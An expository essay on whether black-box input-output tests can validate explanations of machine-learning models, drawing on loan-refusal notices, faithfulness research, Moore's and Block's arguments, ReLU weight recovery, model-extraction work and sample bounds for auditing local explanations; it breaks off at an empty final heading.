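# Whether input-output testing can validate an explanation of how an AI model works

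## What an explanation claims and what an input-output test can see

Lenders, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models to help make decisions about people. Such a model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit past data. No programmer wrote the rule it follows, and people can learn very little by reading the weights. Providers therefore often supply a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision that the provider, a separate method or the model itself produces after the model is built.

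The person who receives an explanation usually can't look inside the model to check it, and often an auditor can't either. Outsiders can sometimes run an input-output test, which many authors call a behavioural or black-box test. They choose or observe some inputs, record the outputs, and compare these with what the explanation would lead them to expect. How much the comparison can establish depends on how much the explanation claims, and even a one-sentence explanation can claim a lot.

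### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the bank gives the explanation "refused because income was too low". A reader could take that as:

- a behavioural claim: with a higher income, and everything else on the form unchanged, the model would have approved the loan;
- a quantity claim: the model computed some measure of the applicant's income and used it to reach the refusal;
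- an algorithm claim: the model compared income with a threshold before doing anything else, and refused because income fell short.

Each claim is stronger than the last in that it commits the bank to more about mechanism, meaning the internal steps and intermediate quantities by which the model turns an input into an output. The behavioural claim commits the bank to nothing about mechanism.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations of this modest kind. In their version of the example, an income of £30,000 led to a refusal and £45,000 would have led to an offer. The general form is that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another had those values been different and all the rest the same. Such a statement describes how the decision depends on facts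 outside the model, and they distinguish it from attempts to convey the model's internal state or logic. Anyone who can query a model can produce such a statement. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) does so for loan refusals, treating the model as a black box throughout. Wachter and colleagues give a practical reason for stopping there. A refused applicant wants to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and in their view none of those aims requires knowing the model's internal logic.

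Contesting a decision is the doubtful item on that list. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a notice does this only if it gives the real reasons, since a lender could otherwise cite something innocuous after refusing someone because of a protected characteristic. Suppose a model requires an income of £40,000 from women and £25,000 from men. For a woman earning £30,000, the behavioural claim that a higher income would have got her the loan is true but badly misleading. Changing the sex on the form would expose the discrimination, but nothing in the explanation suggests that test.

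The quantity claim needs a standard for when a model "uses" something. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from earlier work by Harding, all concerning activations, the numbers that pass between layers inside a neural network as it processes an input. For a pattern of activations to represent income, it must carry information about income, so that a second program could learn to read the income off it. The model must also depend on that information, so that deleting it makes the model worse at its task. Finally, the pattern must be able to misrepresent income, so that replacing the activations from a poor applicant's file with those from a rich applicant's should make the model more likely to treat the poor applicant as rich.

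The algorithm claim also specifies an order of steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify such claims using David Marr's three levels: what a system computes and why, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical hardware. "Income first, then the rest" belongs to the second level because it describes a procedure.

A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. If the model refuses anyone with a low income or a recent bankruptcy, and this applicant had both, then it may well have used income, and even checked it first, but a higher income alone would not have changed the decision. Both claims about the mechanism would then be true, but the behavioural claim would be false.

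Real refusal notices are not much more definite than the invented one. *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, offers lenders sample wordings. These include "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and a statement that the applicant's income "is below our minimum requirement". Taken literally, the first describes a comparison between income and the size of the loan, and the second describes a fixed minimum. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it can't just choose the closest sample wording. If it considers only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The notice is therefore roughly a quantity claim, because it must name the factors the lender actually considered but can leave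 out the procedure.

### The forms explanations take

Many explanations do not come as a sentence with "because" in it. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a well-known method of this kind, LIME. It makes altered copies of the input, collects the model's outputs on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The weights in the sum are the explanation. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, instead divides up a single prediction:

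$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for this applicant, $\phi_0$ is the output expected before any of the applicant's $M$ features are known, and $\phi_i$ is feature $i$'s share. Each share is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known.

A share of this sort can differ from how much the score would change if the feature changed, though the two are easy to confuse. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant's short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method closely related to SHAP splits the joint 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting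 the credit history alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason would.

A local rule is a simple condition meant to match the model's output in a region around one input, such as "refuse if income is under £40,000 and there is no guarantor". Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, score a rule partly by how often other inputs that meet its condition get the same output. This works when the rule specifies its region. Feature attributions sometimes don't specify one, so it is unclear which other inputs they cover.

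Documentation is the provider's own description of the system, ranging from a brief "model card" to full records of training and testing. A language model can also answer when a user asks why it gave a reply. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that the same weights produce both the reply and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever led to the reply. They see little evidence that it does. The model learns what explanations should look like from human annotators who cannot see its workings, so training favours convincing explanations.

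Attributions and highlighted inputs are ambiguous. Highlighting a set of words might mean that the output depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce it. Attribution scores might be meant to predict how the output will change, to rank the features, or only to pick out the top few. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge whether such an explanation is accurate until someone specifies what claim it is meant to make, and that this choice must be based on how people will use the explanation.

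### Faithful, or only convincing

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers usually contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of this distinction.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an imagined system to show that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model at all. The system highlights the supposedly important words in a text. When the model's answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they get better at telling which answers to trust. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people to grade faithfulness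 by eye, arguing that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.

The phrase "true reasoning process" can refer to either of two standards, and much of the literature on testing depends on which one an author means. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it correctly predicts the model's outputs on related inputs, and mechanistic faithfulness if it correctly describes the internal steps that produced the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this distinction, calling the mechanistic standard "explanatory faithfulness" and defining it in measurable terms. A step-by-step explanation implies intermediate values at each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that those values match the model's activations.

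*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) notes that post-hoc methods typically aim at the behavioural standard. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly ask only that an explanation correspond to how the model behaves near the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this standard to language models' explanations of themselves, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The standard is reasonable, but a reader told that an explanation is "faithful" may well take this as a finding about mechanism, when the researchers measured prediction.

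### What a tester can reach

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter the whole system, including its weights and activations. Grey-box access covers the levels in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

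How much access auditors should have is a policy dispute. Even *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which defends black-box access, presents it as the minimum for an informative audit. A major strength of black-box access is that it provides direct evidence of how the actual system behaves. A refused applicant usually has less evidence than that, with only the form they submitted and the answer they received.

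### How a test bears on a claim

The two wordings from the CFPB's sample notices show what a test can and cannot do. Suppose the applicant on £30,000 had asked to borrow £10,000. One explanation is that the model has a fixed income floor of £40,000, and a rival is that it requires an income of at least four times the loan. Both fit the refusal. If a tester raises the income on the form to £45,000 and the model approves, the floor explanation passes the test, but so does the rival, because both predict approval. A better test, which would rule out one of the two whatever the result, leaves the income at £30,000 and cuts the loan to £7,000. The model should approve this application under the four-times rule, which requires an income of only £28,000, and refuse it under the fixed floor.

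Probability theory states the point exactly. A test result changes the odds between a claim $C$ and a rival $R$ by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid C)}{P(\text{result} \mid R)}$$

If $C$ and $R$ both made the result certain, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many such tests the explanation passes. If $C$ ruled the result out and $R$ allowed it, the factor is 0, which eliminates $C$.

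Input-output tests can also refute claims about mechanism. If the claim is that the model checks income against a £40,000 floor before anything else and refuses everyone below it, one approval at £35,000 refutes it without anyone looking inside the model. But input-output tests can't confirm that the model checks income first. Suppose one model checks income and then debts, another checks debts and then income, and both refuse an applicant who fails either check. "Income first" is true only of the first model, but the two give the same output on every possible form, so no input-output test can show which one the bank is running. There are formal proofs of this limit. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) observes that, similarly, two scientific models can reproduce a phenomenon's inputs and outputs perfectly while only one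 shares its internal structure.

Inferring a model's mechanism from its outputs therefore requires a further premise. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They record this as an assumption of the field and leave open whether it is valid. It is false as a general principle, since the two loan models are a counterexample, but it might still hold, or nearly hold, for some restricted class of models.

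Input-output testing is better at checking claims about behaviour, but how much better depends on the claim's scope. "With £45,000 the model would have approved this applicant" concerns a single input, so one query settles it if the model always gives the same answer to the same form. "The model refuses everyone under £40,000" covers more forms than anyone could submit. A single counterexample refutes it, but passing tests make it more credible only for applicants like those tested. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about safety, arguing that black-box methods can show that failures exist by finding inputs that trigger them, but that without additional assumptions no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are none.

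To judge the evidence for an explanation that has passed its tests, we need to know which of its claims about the model the tests could have shown to be false, and which other explanations of the model would also have passed.

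## Theory: when outputs determine the mechanism and when they do not

The two loan models that check income and debts in different orders illustrate a general problem. With an even smaller example, we can list everything a tester could see.

Suppose a bank screens applications for mismatched paperwork. Let $a$ be 1 if the applicant claims to be self-employed and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the file contains business accounts. The bank wants to flag a file when exactly one of the two is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Here are two ways to compute it:

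- program A: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- program B: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Program A flags any file with either feature, unless it has both. Program B looks for each kind of mismatch separately.

| a | b | A: a OR b | A: a AND b | Output of A | B: a AND NOT b | B: b AND NOT a | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
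| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns agree in all four rows, which cover every possible input. Suppose the bank explains that its program "computes a AND b on the way". This is true of A but false of B, because nothing B computes has the values 0, 0, 0, 1 down the table. Someone who can only submit files can't find out which program the bank is running. Every result was certain under either program, so even the full set of tests leaves the odds of A versus B unchanged.

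The difference still matters when someone changes the program. If an engineer makes the step that computes a AND b always return 0, program A starts flagging every self-employed applicant who sent in accounts. Program B has no such step to disable. There can also be more than two candidates. Researchers who searched small neural networks trained on exclusive-or found many rival circuits.

### What a record of outputs leaves open

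A record of outputs can fall short of a mechanism in three ways, and only one of them is a shortage of tests.

One reason outputs may not determine the mechanism is that some inputs remain untested. Until someone submits a file with $a = b = 1$, the other three rows fit both OR and exclusive-or, and that one query distinguishes them. For a form with 30 yes-or-no boxes, a complete table would take $2^{30}$ queries, or just over a billion, so in practice testers leave most of it blank.

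Another is that different algorithms can share the same complete table, as A and B do. More testing doesn't help at all here.

Finally, engineers can build the same algorithm in different ways. One bank might run program A as software on a server, and another might wire it into a chip. Outputs won't show which bank uses the chip, but this rarely matters for explaining a decision, since both versions compute a AND b as an intermediate step.

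In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied the problem of untested inputs for machines with memory. Each machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and each input can move it to a new state, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. The experimenter can choose inputs and read outputs but can't open the machine.

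Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it beyond the experiment's results. Suppose the experiment consists of 1,000 button presses. We can design a second machine that copies the first but also counts the presses, and behaves differently from press 1,001 onward. The experiment produces the same record for both. A longer experiment would distinguish these two machines, but it could not rule out a machine that starts to differ only after the longer experiment ends.

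Suppose the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, and knows that the machine can get from any state to any other. Moore also proved that some finite experiment will then distinguish the machine from every other machine that meets the same conditions but behaves differently. The limit rules out the counting machine, which needs too many states. Without this knowledge of the machine's internals, which the experimenter has to get some other way, no finite experiment would be enough. Even with it, the experiment identifies only the machine's behaviour, so it can't distinguish two machines that agree on every sequence of inputs, as A and B do.

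### The same behaviour from a stored list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one was intelligent. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible, and a machine that uses the list to talk to a judge for an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. The machine can respond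 sensibly to anything the judge types in that hour, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

Block accepts that Martians who reasoned by quite different procedures from ours could still be intelligent. His argument requires only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Testing explanations does not require settling this dispute about what intelligence is. "It looked the answer up" and "it worked the answer out" are different claims about mechanism, and the same transcript can fit both.

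Nobody could build the list. Even if the judge had only ten choices for each word, there would be $10^{100}$ possible remarks of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. If a tester knows that a system fits in a data centre and finds that it responds well to remarks picked at random from that range, the tester can conclude that it isn't working from a complete list. This conclusion depends on knowing the system's size, much as Moore's positive result depends on a limit on the number of states. Knowing the size doesn't help distinguish programs A and B, which are about equally small.

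Psychologists have long had this problem with people, because they can't observe the steps of thought directly. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) frames the problem in terms of two kinds of equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same architecture, meaning the same built-in basic operations (Dawson, 2022, *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*).

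Programs A and B are only weakly equivalent. The condition about architecture is easy to overlook. Both programs use AND, OR and NOT as their basic operations, but a processor with a built-in exclusive-or instruction could do the whole computation in one step, and neither program would correctly describe how that processor works. Any claim about a model's steps therefore depends on what counts as a single step.

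### When the form of the model is known

So far the news for testers has been mostly bad. It gets much better if they know what kind of model they are testing. Suppose a tester knows that a bank's model multiplies each of two features by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + c$$

There are three unknowns, and three queries find them:

- $f(0,0) = 5$, so $c = 5$;
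- $f(1,0) = 8$, so $w_1 = 8 - 5 = 3$;
- $f(0,1) = 3$, so $w_2 = 3 - 5 = -2$.

The tester now knows that the rule is $5 + 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and can predict the scores of untested applicants. For example, $f(10,4) = 5 + 30 - 8 = 27$.

Almost all of that knowledge came from assuming that the model is linear. The nonlinear rule $5 + 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 7x_1x_2$ gives the same three answers, because at least one feature was 0 in every query, which makes the last term 0. A fourth query at $(1,1)$ would distinguish the two rules, since the linear one gives 6 and the nonlinear one gives 13. But if the answer is 6, adding $7x_1x_2(x_1 - 1)$ to the linear rule produces another nonlinear rule that fits all four results. Some nonlinear rule will fit any finite set of results, so queries can disprove that a model is linear but can't prove it.

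Knowing that the outputs follow a linear rule is also not enough to determine how the model computes them. Let $x_1$ be income and $x_2$ debts. As with exclusive-or, two different computations can give the same outputs. A program that calculates $2(x_1 - x_2) + x_1 + 5$ matches $5 + 3x_1 - 2x_2$ for every applicant, but it first subtracts debts from income. A tester can therefore infer the mechanism from the three queries only if they already know that the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

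The tester also needs to see the score. If the bank reveals only whether the score is above 0, then $10 + 6x_1 - 4x_2$ leads to the same decision as $5 + 3x_1 - 2x_2$ for every applicant, and the tester cannot use any query to determine which weights the bank is using.

### Recovering a neural network's weights

Neural networks are usually far from linear. In one common type, though, each neuron is linear apart from a single switch. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Here is a network with one input and one such neuron:

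$$f(x) = 1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$$

The output of $1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$ stays at 1 until $x$ reaches 3 and then rises with slope 2. A tester who queries points along the line can find the bend and measure the change of slope, which nearly determines the network. The tester still can't distinguish it from $1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 6)$, which computes the same function with the neuron's incoming weight and constant doubled and its outgoing weight halved.

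Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that this idea extends to networks with many inputs and layers, although researchers had commonly assumed that nobody could recover a network from its outputs. With many inputs, a neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. A later neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, because the signals reaching the later neuron change there. So when two boundaries cross and one bends, the bent one belongs to the deeper neuron. The amount of bending reveals the weight connecting the two neurons.

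The algorithm first queries points along long random lines and compares slopes between neighbouring points to find where the output bends. It then queries around each bend to find the direction of the boundary there, and checks whether the same flat boundary continues far away. If it does, the neuron that produces it is in the first layer, and the boundary's equation gives the neuron's weights, up to scale and sign. To find the next layer, the algorithm follows the remaining boundaries to where they cross those already identified, which also determines the missing signs.

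The result is the network up to reordering and rescaling. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, does not change any output, and neither does the kind of doubling and halving shown above.

Rolnick and Körding tested the method on small networks, some untrained and some trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. The method sometimes missed a few second-layer weights. Some misses are unavoidable, because if an earlier neuron is always off when a later one is on, slightly changing the weight between them does not affect the output. The method does not work if noise is added to the outputs.

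The exclusive-or programs show how much this kind of knowledge is worth. Both have simple ReLU versions:

- network A: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$
- network B: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$

On the four ordinary files, the second neuron in network A computes a AND b, while the neurons in network B detect the two cases where a and b differ. The two networks give the same outputs on all four files. But if a tester enters $a = b = 0.5$, which has no meaning in a bank's files, network A returns 1 and network B returns 0, so this input distinguishes the two mechanisms.

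This works only if the system accepts such an input, and a web form with tick boxes or a chat window that takes whole words may not. The tester must also know that the system is one of these two networks, since another kind of model could agree with network A at 0.5 and work quite differently. If the tester does recover the weights, they have a working copy to inspect, which is close to white-box access. They still need to interpret the copy, but they can now test claims about its intermediate quantities.

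### What later work has added

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) points out that Rolnick and Körding's earlier argument establishes uniqueness only among networks that satisfy their geometric assumptions. It leaves open whether a network outside that class could compute the same function with different weights. The 2026 paper's title makes a broader claim, about identifiability among all possible settings of the weights.

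Most of the other work comes from security researchers, who worry that outsiders could steal a confidential model by querying it. A 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov was far more accurate than an earlier method and used a hundredth of the queries, according to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026). *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) notes that the attack relied on the attacker knowing the network's architecture. In deep networks, attackers had trouble working out each neuron's sign, meaning the side of its boundary on which it is active.

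*Beyond Scalar Probes* gets more out of each boundary by using networks with several outputs. Put the slope of every output with respect to every input into a table $J$, and compare the table on the two sides of a neuron's boundary. The difference has a simple form:

$$J_{\text{on}} - J_{\text{off}} = u\,v^{\top}$$

Here $v$ lists how the neuron responds to each input, and $u$ lists how each output responds to the neuron. If the model has a single output, $u is one number, but if it has several, $u$ carries information about the later layers.

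These methods need the network's raw numerical outputs, but many services return only a label such as "approve". Chen and colleagues found a way to extract networks from labels alone with a manageable number of queries, but the computing time grew exponentially. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues then announced a polynomial-time method, meaning its computing time grows much more slowly with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions that claim, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses how to extract the whole network from labels. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, when the attacker doesn't know the architecture.

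Each of these papers removes a requirement of earlier attacks, but they all still assume that the network belongs to a known family. When nobody knows what kind of system is being tested, none of them justifies concluding that it is a ReLU network with certain weights because its outputs match those of such a network on the queries tried.

By contrast, the problem is much easier for a tester who can read the activations. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) considers fully connected networks with known layer widths and a smooth activation function that never gives the same value for two different sums. If no layer that feeds another has more than $d$ units, counting the inputs as a layer, then $d + 1$ queries determine every weight in almost every such network. This is essentially the three-query calculation repeated for each neuron. A neuron with two incoming weights and a constant has three unknowns,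 so a tester who can see its inputs and output needs three readings to solve for them. The activations also determine the order of the neurons and the scale of the weights.

### What chosen inputs can refute

Testers who don't know the form of a system can still rule out some explanations of how it works. In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. According to the course provider FutureLearn, a commission tested him extensively in 1904, found no trickery and concluded that his talents were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose book *Clever Hans* describes the investigation, then varied the conditions. Hans did worse when the questioner stood further away, and his accuracy fell to nearly zero when the questioner was out of sight or didn't know the answer.

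Pfungst concluded that Hans was reacting to slight movements that questioners made without realising it. A horse that calculates and a horse that reads its questioner would both answer correctly when the questioner knows the answer, but only the horse that calculates should still succeed when the questioner doesn't.

The claim that Hans could calculate could be refuted because it implied that his answers shouldn't depend on what the questioner knew. Somebody still had to think of varying the questioner's knowledge, and the commission's extensive tests had left the question unsettled. Pfungst's experiments showed that Hans's correct answers depended on seeing a questioner who knew the answer, but they didn't show how his brain got from seeing a movement to ceasing to tap.

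ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and filling in stock replies. If a user mentioned a father, it replied with a question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked to be left alone with it, but Block notes that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long when they set out to explore what it could do.

### Response times and errors

Outsiders can sometimes observe more than a system's answers. For example, they may be able to measure how long the system takes to respond, which can distinguish programs that give the same answer to every input.

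Suppose programs A and B skip their second bracket whenever the first settles the answer. Program A can stop early only on the file with $a = b = 0$, where "a OR b" is false. Program B can stop early only on the file with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, where its first bracket is true. If skipping a bracket saves a measurable amount of time, we can tell which program is running by checking which file it finishes fastest. Total time isn't enough, because it also depends on how fast the computer is. If both programs always evaluate everything, timing doesn't help.

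Pylyshyn bases a test of equivalence on this idea. Two programs pass if the resources they use vary with the input in the same way. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. A fixed series of steps counts the same as a single step, so without the early stopping, programs A and B would pass even though they are different algorithms.

Dawson describes a well-known experiment in which Saul Sternberg used timing to distinguish two procedures that give the same answers. People memorised a short list and then said as quickly as they could whether a given item was on it. They might search the whole list every time, or stop when they found the item. If each comparison takes time $t$, a full search of $n$ items takes $nt$ whether the answer is yes or no, whereas a search that stops takes $\frac{n+1}{2}t$ on average when the answer is yes. For six items, that is $6t$ against $3.5t$.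 Sternberg found that longer lists slowed "yes" and "no" answers equally, which fits the full search.

Sternberg's results don't show that people search the whole list one item at a time, because a mind that compared all the items at once, but more slowly when there were more of them, could produce the same response times. In *Cognitive Architectures*, another chapter of the same book, Dawson uses Sternberg's experiment as an example of results from which psychologists can infer different processes.

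Inferring an algorithm from timing also requires a reason to think that time reflects the number of steps. Pylyshyn gives the example of a computer that takes longer on one occasion because its disk arm has further to travel, which reveals nothing about the algorithm. With people, the instructions can affect timing. In one experiment, people took longer to answer questions about two places on a memorised map when the places were further apart, which suggested that they were scanning a mental picture. Liam Bannon suspected that they took longer because the instructions asked them to press a button when they "arrived". When he asked only for the compass direction from one place to the other, distance no longer affected how long people took. Timing is even weaker evidence about a neural network that performs the same number of operations on every input, since any variation probably comes from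 the hardware or from waiting in a queue.

Errors can be more revealing than correct answers, because every correct method gives the same correct answers. A child who writes that 52 − 17 is 45 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A teacher can test this by setting 64 − 38, which the child should then answer with 34. Pylyshyn cites a model called BUGGY, whose designers inferred a large number of detailed rules from children's wrong answers in subtraction and found that errors that had looked careless were systematic.

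If a system always gives the same output for the same input, however, its errors are part of its output table. They can rule out candidates with a different table but can't distinguish between two with the same table. Occasional malfunctions sometimes can. Suppose that steps in a program sometimes return 0 when they should return 1. On the file with $a = b = 1$, program A will then sometimes raise a false flag because its a AND b step has failed. Program B never will, because on that file every step after reading the inputs returns 0 anyway. This inference again depends on knowing something about the inside of the system, in this case how its parts fail.

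Philosophers disagree about how much behavioural evidence can show about a mechanism. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can help us choose between computational models of the mind unless each kind of state in the models corresponds to a kind of brain state, so psychologists also need to study the brain. Pylyshyn addresses the broader doubt that behaviour can never decide between models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replies that physics would then be hopeless too, because infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations, including some in which the earth is flat. Scientists prefer theories that explain many observations with few adjustable parts, and they trust a method more when other methods agree with it.

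That is a good reply to someone who doubts that the earth is round, but it is less helpful for choosing between programs A and B, which are about equally simple and explain the same four observations.

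## Theory: how many queries it takes to check local explanations

An explanation can be hard to check even when it makes no claim about mechanism. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains: "We refuse people with an income between £25,000 and £40,000 and no guarantor." This is a claim about behaviour, so input-output tests can in principle settle how accurate it is. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses how much data that takes when outsiders don't trust the provider.

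### A region and a simple rule

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. The region $R_x$ is a set of inputs around the applicant $x$, and $g_x$ is a simple rule meant to match the model $f$ inside it. In the bank's explanation, the region is everyone in that income range without a guarantor, and the rule is "refuse". Researchers call a box-shaped region with a single answer an anchor. LIME doesn't state a region, and neither do gradient-based methods, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature. In their framework, both count as giving a linear rule inside a small ball around the input.

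The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gets the model's decision wrong:

$$L(x) = P\big(g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big)$$

Here $x'$ is a random member of the population the model is used on. If the model approves 8% of the applicants in the bank's region, the local loss is 8%.

To score all the explanations together, the auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$, say 10%. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least $\gamma$. An average would be less useful, because an average local loss of 5% could mean that everyone gets a slightly inaccurate explanation or that a tenth of applicants get one that is wrong half the time.

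A provider can always reduce the local loss to zero by shrinking the region until it contains only the applicant, but then the explanation just repeats the decision. Region size therefore matters too. Locality, written $\lambda$, is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers, so a low value means that at least one region is very small.

The auditor sees $n$ people drawn at random from the population, along with the decision and explanation each one received. Applicants who pool their letters from the bank are in roughly this position. The auditor can't choose the inputs and has to estimate the explainability loss from this sample.

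### Why small regions need large samples

The main theorem is a lower bound. For any auditing method and almost any population, there is a model and a set of box-shaped, single-answer explanations with locality $\lambda$ for which the auditor's estimate is inaccurate at least a third of the time whenever

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the same in every case. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the larger of two margins, one on the final estimate and one on the threshold $\gamma$, and must be below 1/48. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the sample the auditor needs grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. "Almost any population" excludes some simple cases, such as forms with only tick boxes.

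To measure the local loss of one explanation, the auditor needs other people from its region. If the region covers one person in a million, a sample of a thousand will usually contain nobody else from it. Combining weak evidence from many regions does not always solve this. Suppose half the explanations in one version of a model have a local loss of 0 and half have 20%, while in another version they all have 10%. With a threshold of 15%, the explainability loss is 50% in the first version and 0 in the second. But if the auditor has only one other person from each region, the rule fails for 10% of these people in both versions, so the auditor can't tell the versions apart.

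Two people from each region would help the auditor tell the two versions apart, because the rule fails for both people in 2% of regions in the first version and 1% in the second. The proof uses more elaborate pairs of versions, for which even several people per region don't help. With both margins at 1%, samples of up to 23 people from each region give the auditor no information about which version it is, although the explainability loss is about 50% in one and 54% in the other.

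This also explains why the exponent is slightly below 1. Two people in the sample will fall in the same region by chance once $n$ reaches roughly $\sqrt{1/\lambda}$, as in the birthday problem. For 24 people to fall in the same region, $n$ has to be much closer to $1/\lambda$.

A second theorem gives an upper bound, using a simple audit that works if the sample is large enough. The auditor splits the sample in two. For each person in the first part, the auditor finds the people in the second part who fall in that person's region, and counts how often the rule disagrees with the model. The final estimate is the share of these explanations with a measured loss above $\gamma$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the audit needs about this many people:

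$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the margin on the threshold, as a fraction of $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the margin on the final estimate. The first term covers the explanations to be checked, and the second ensures that even the smallest region contains enough people. Both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$, but their other factors differ greatly.

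### Three spheres

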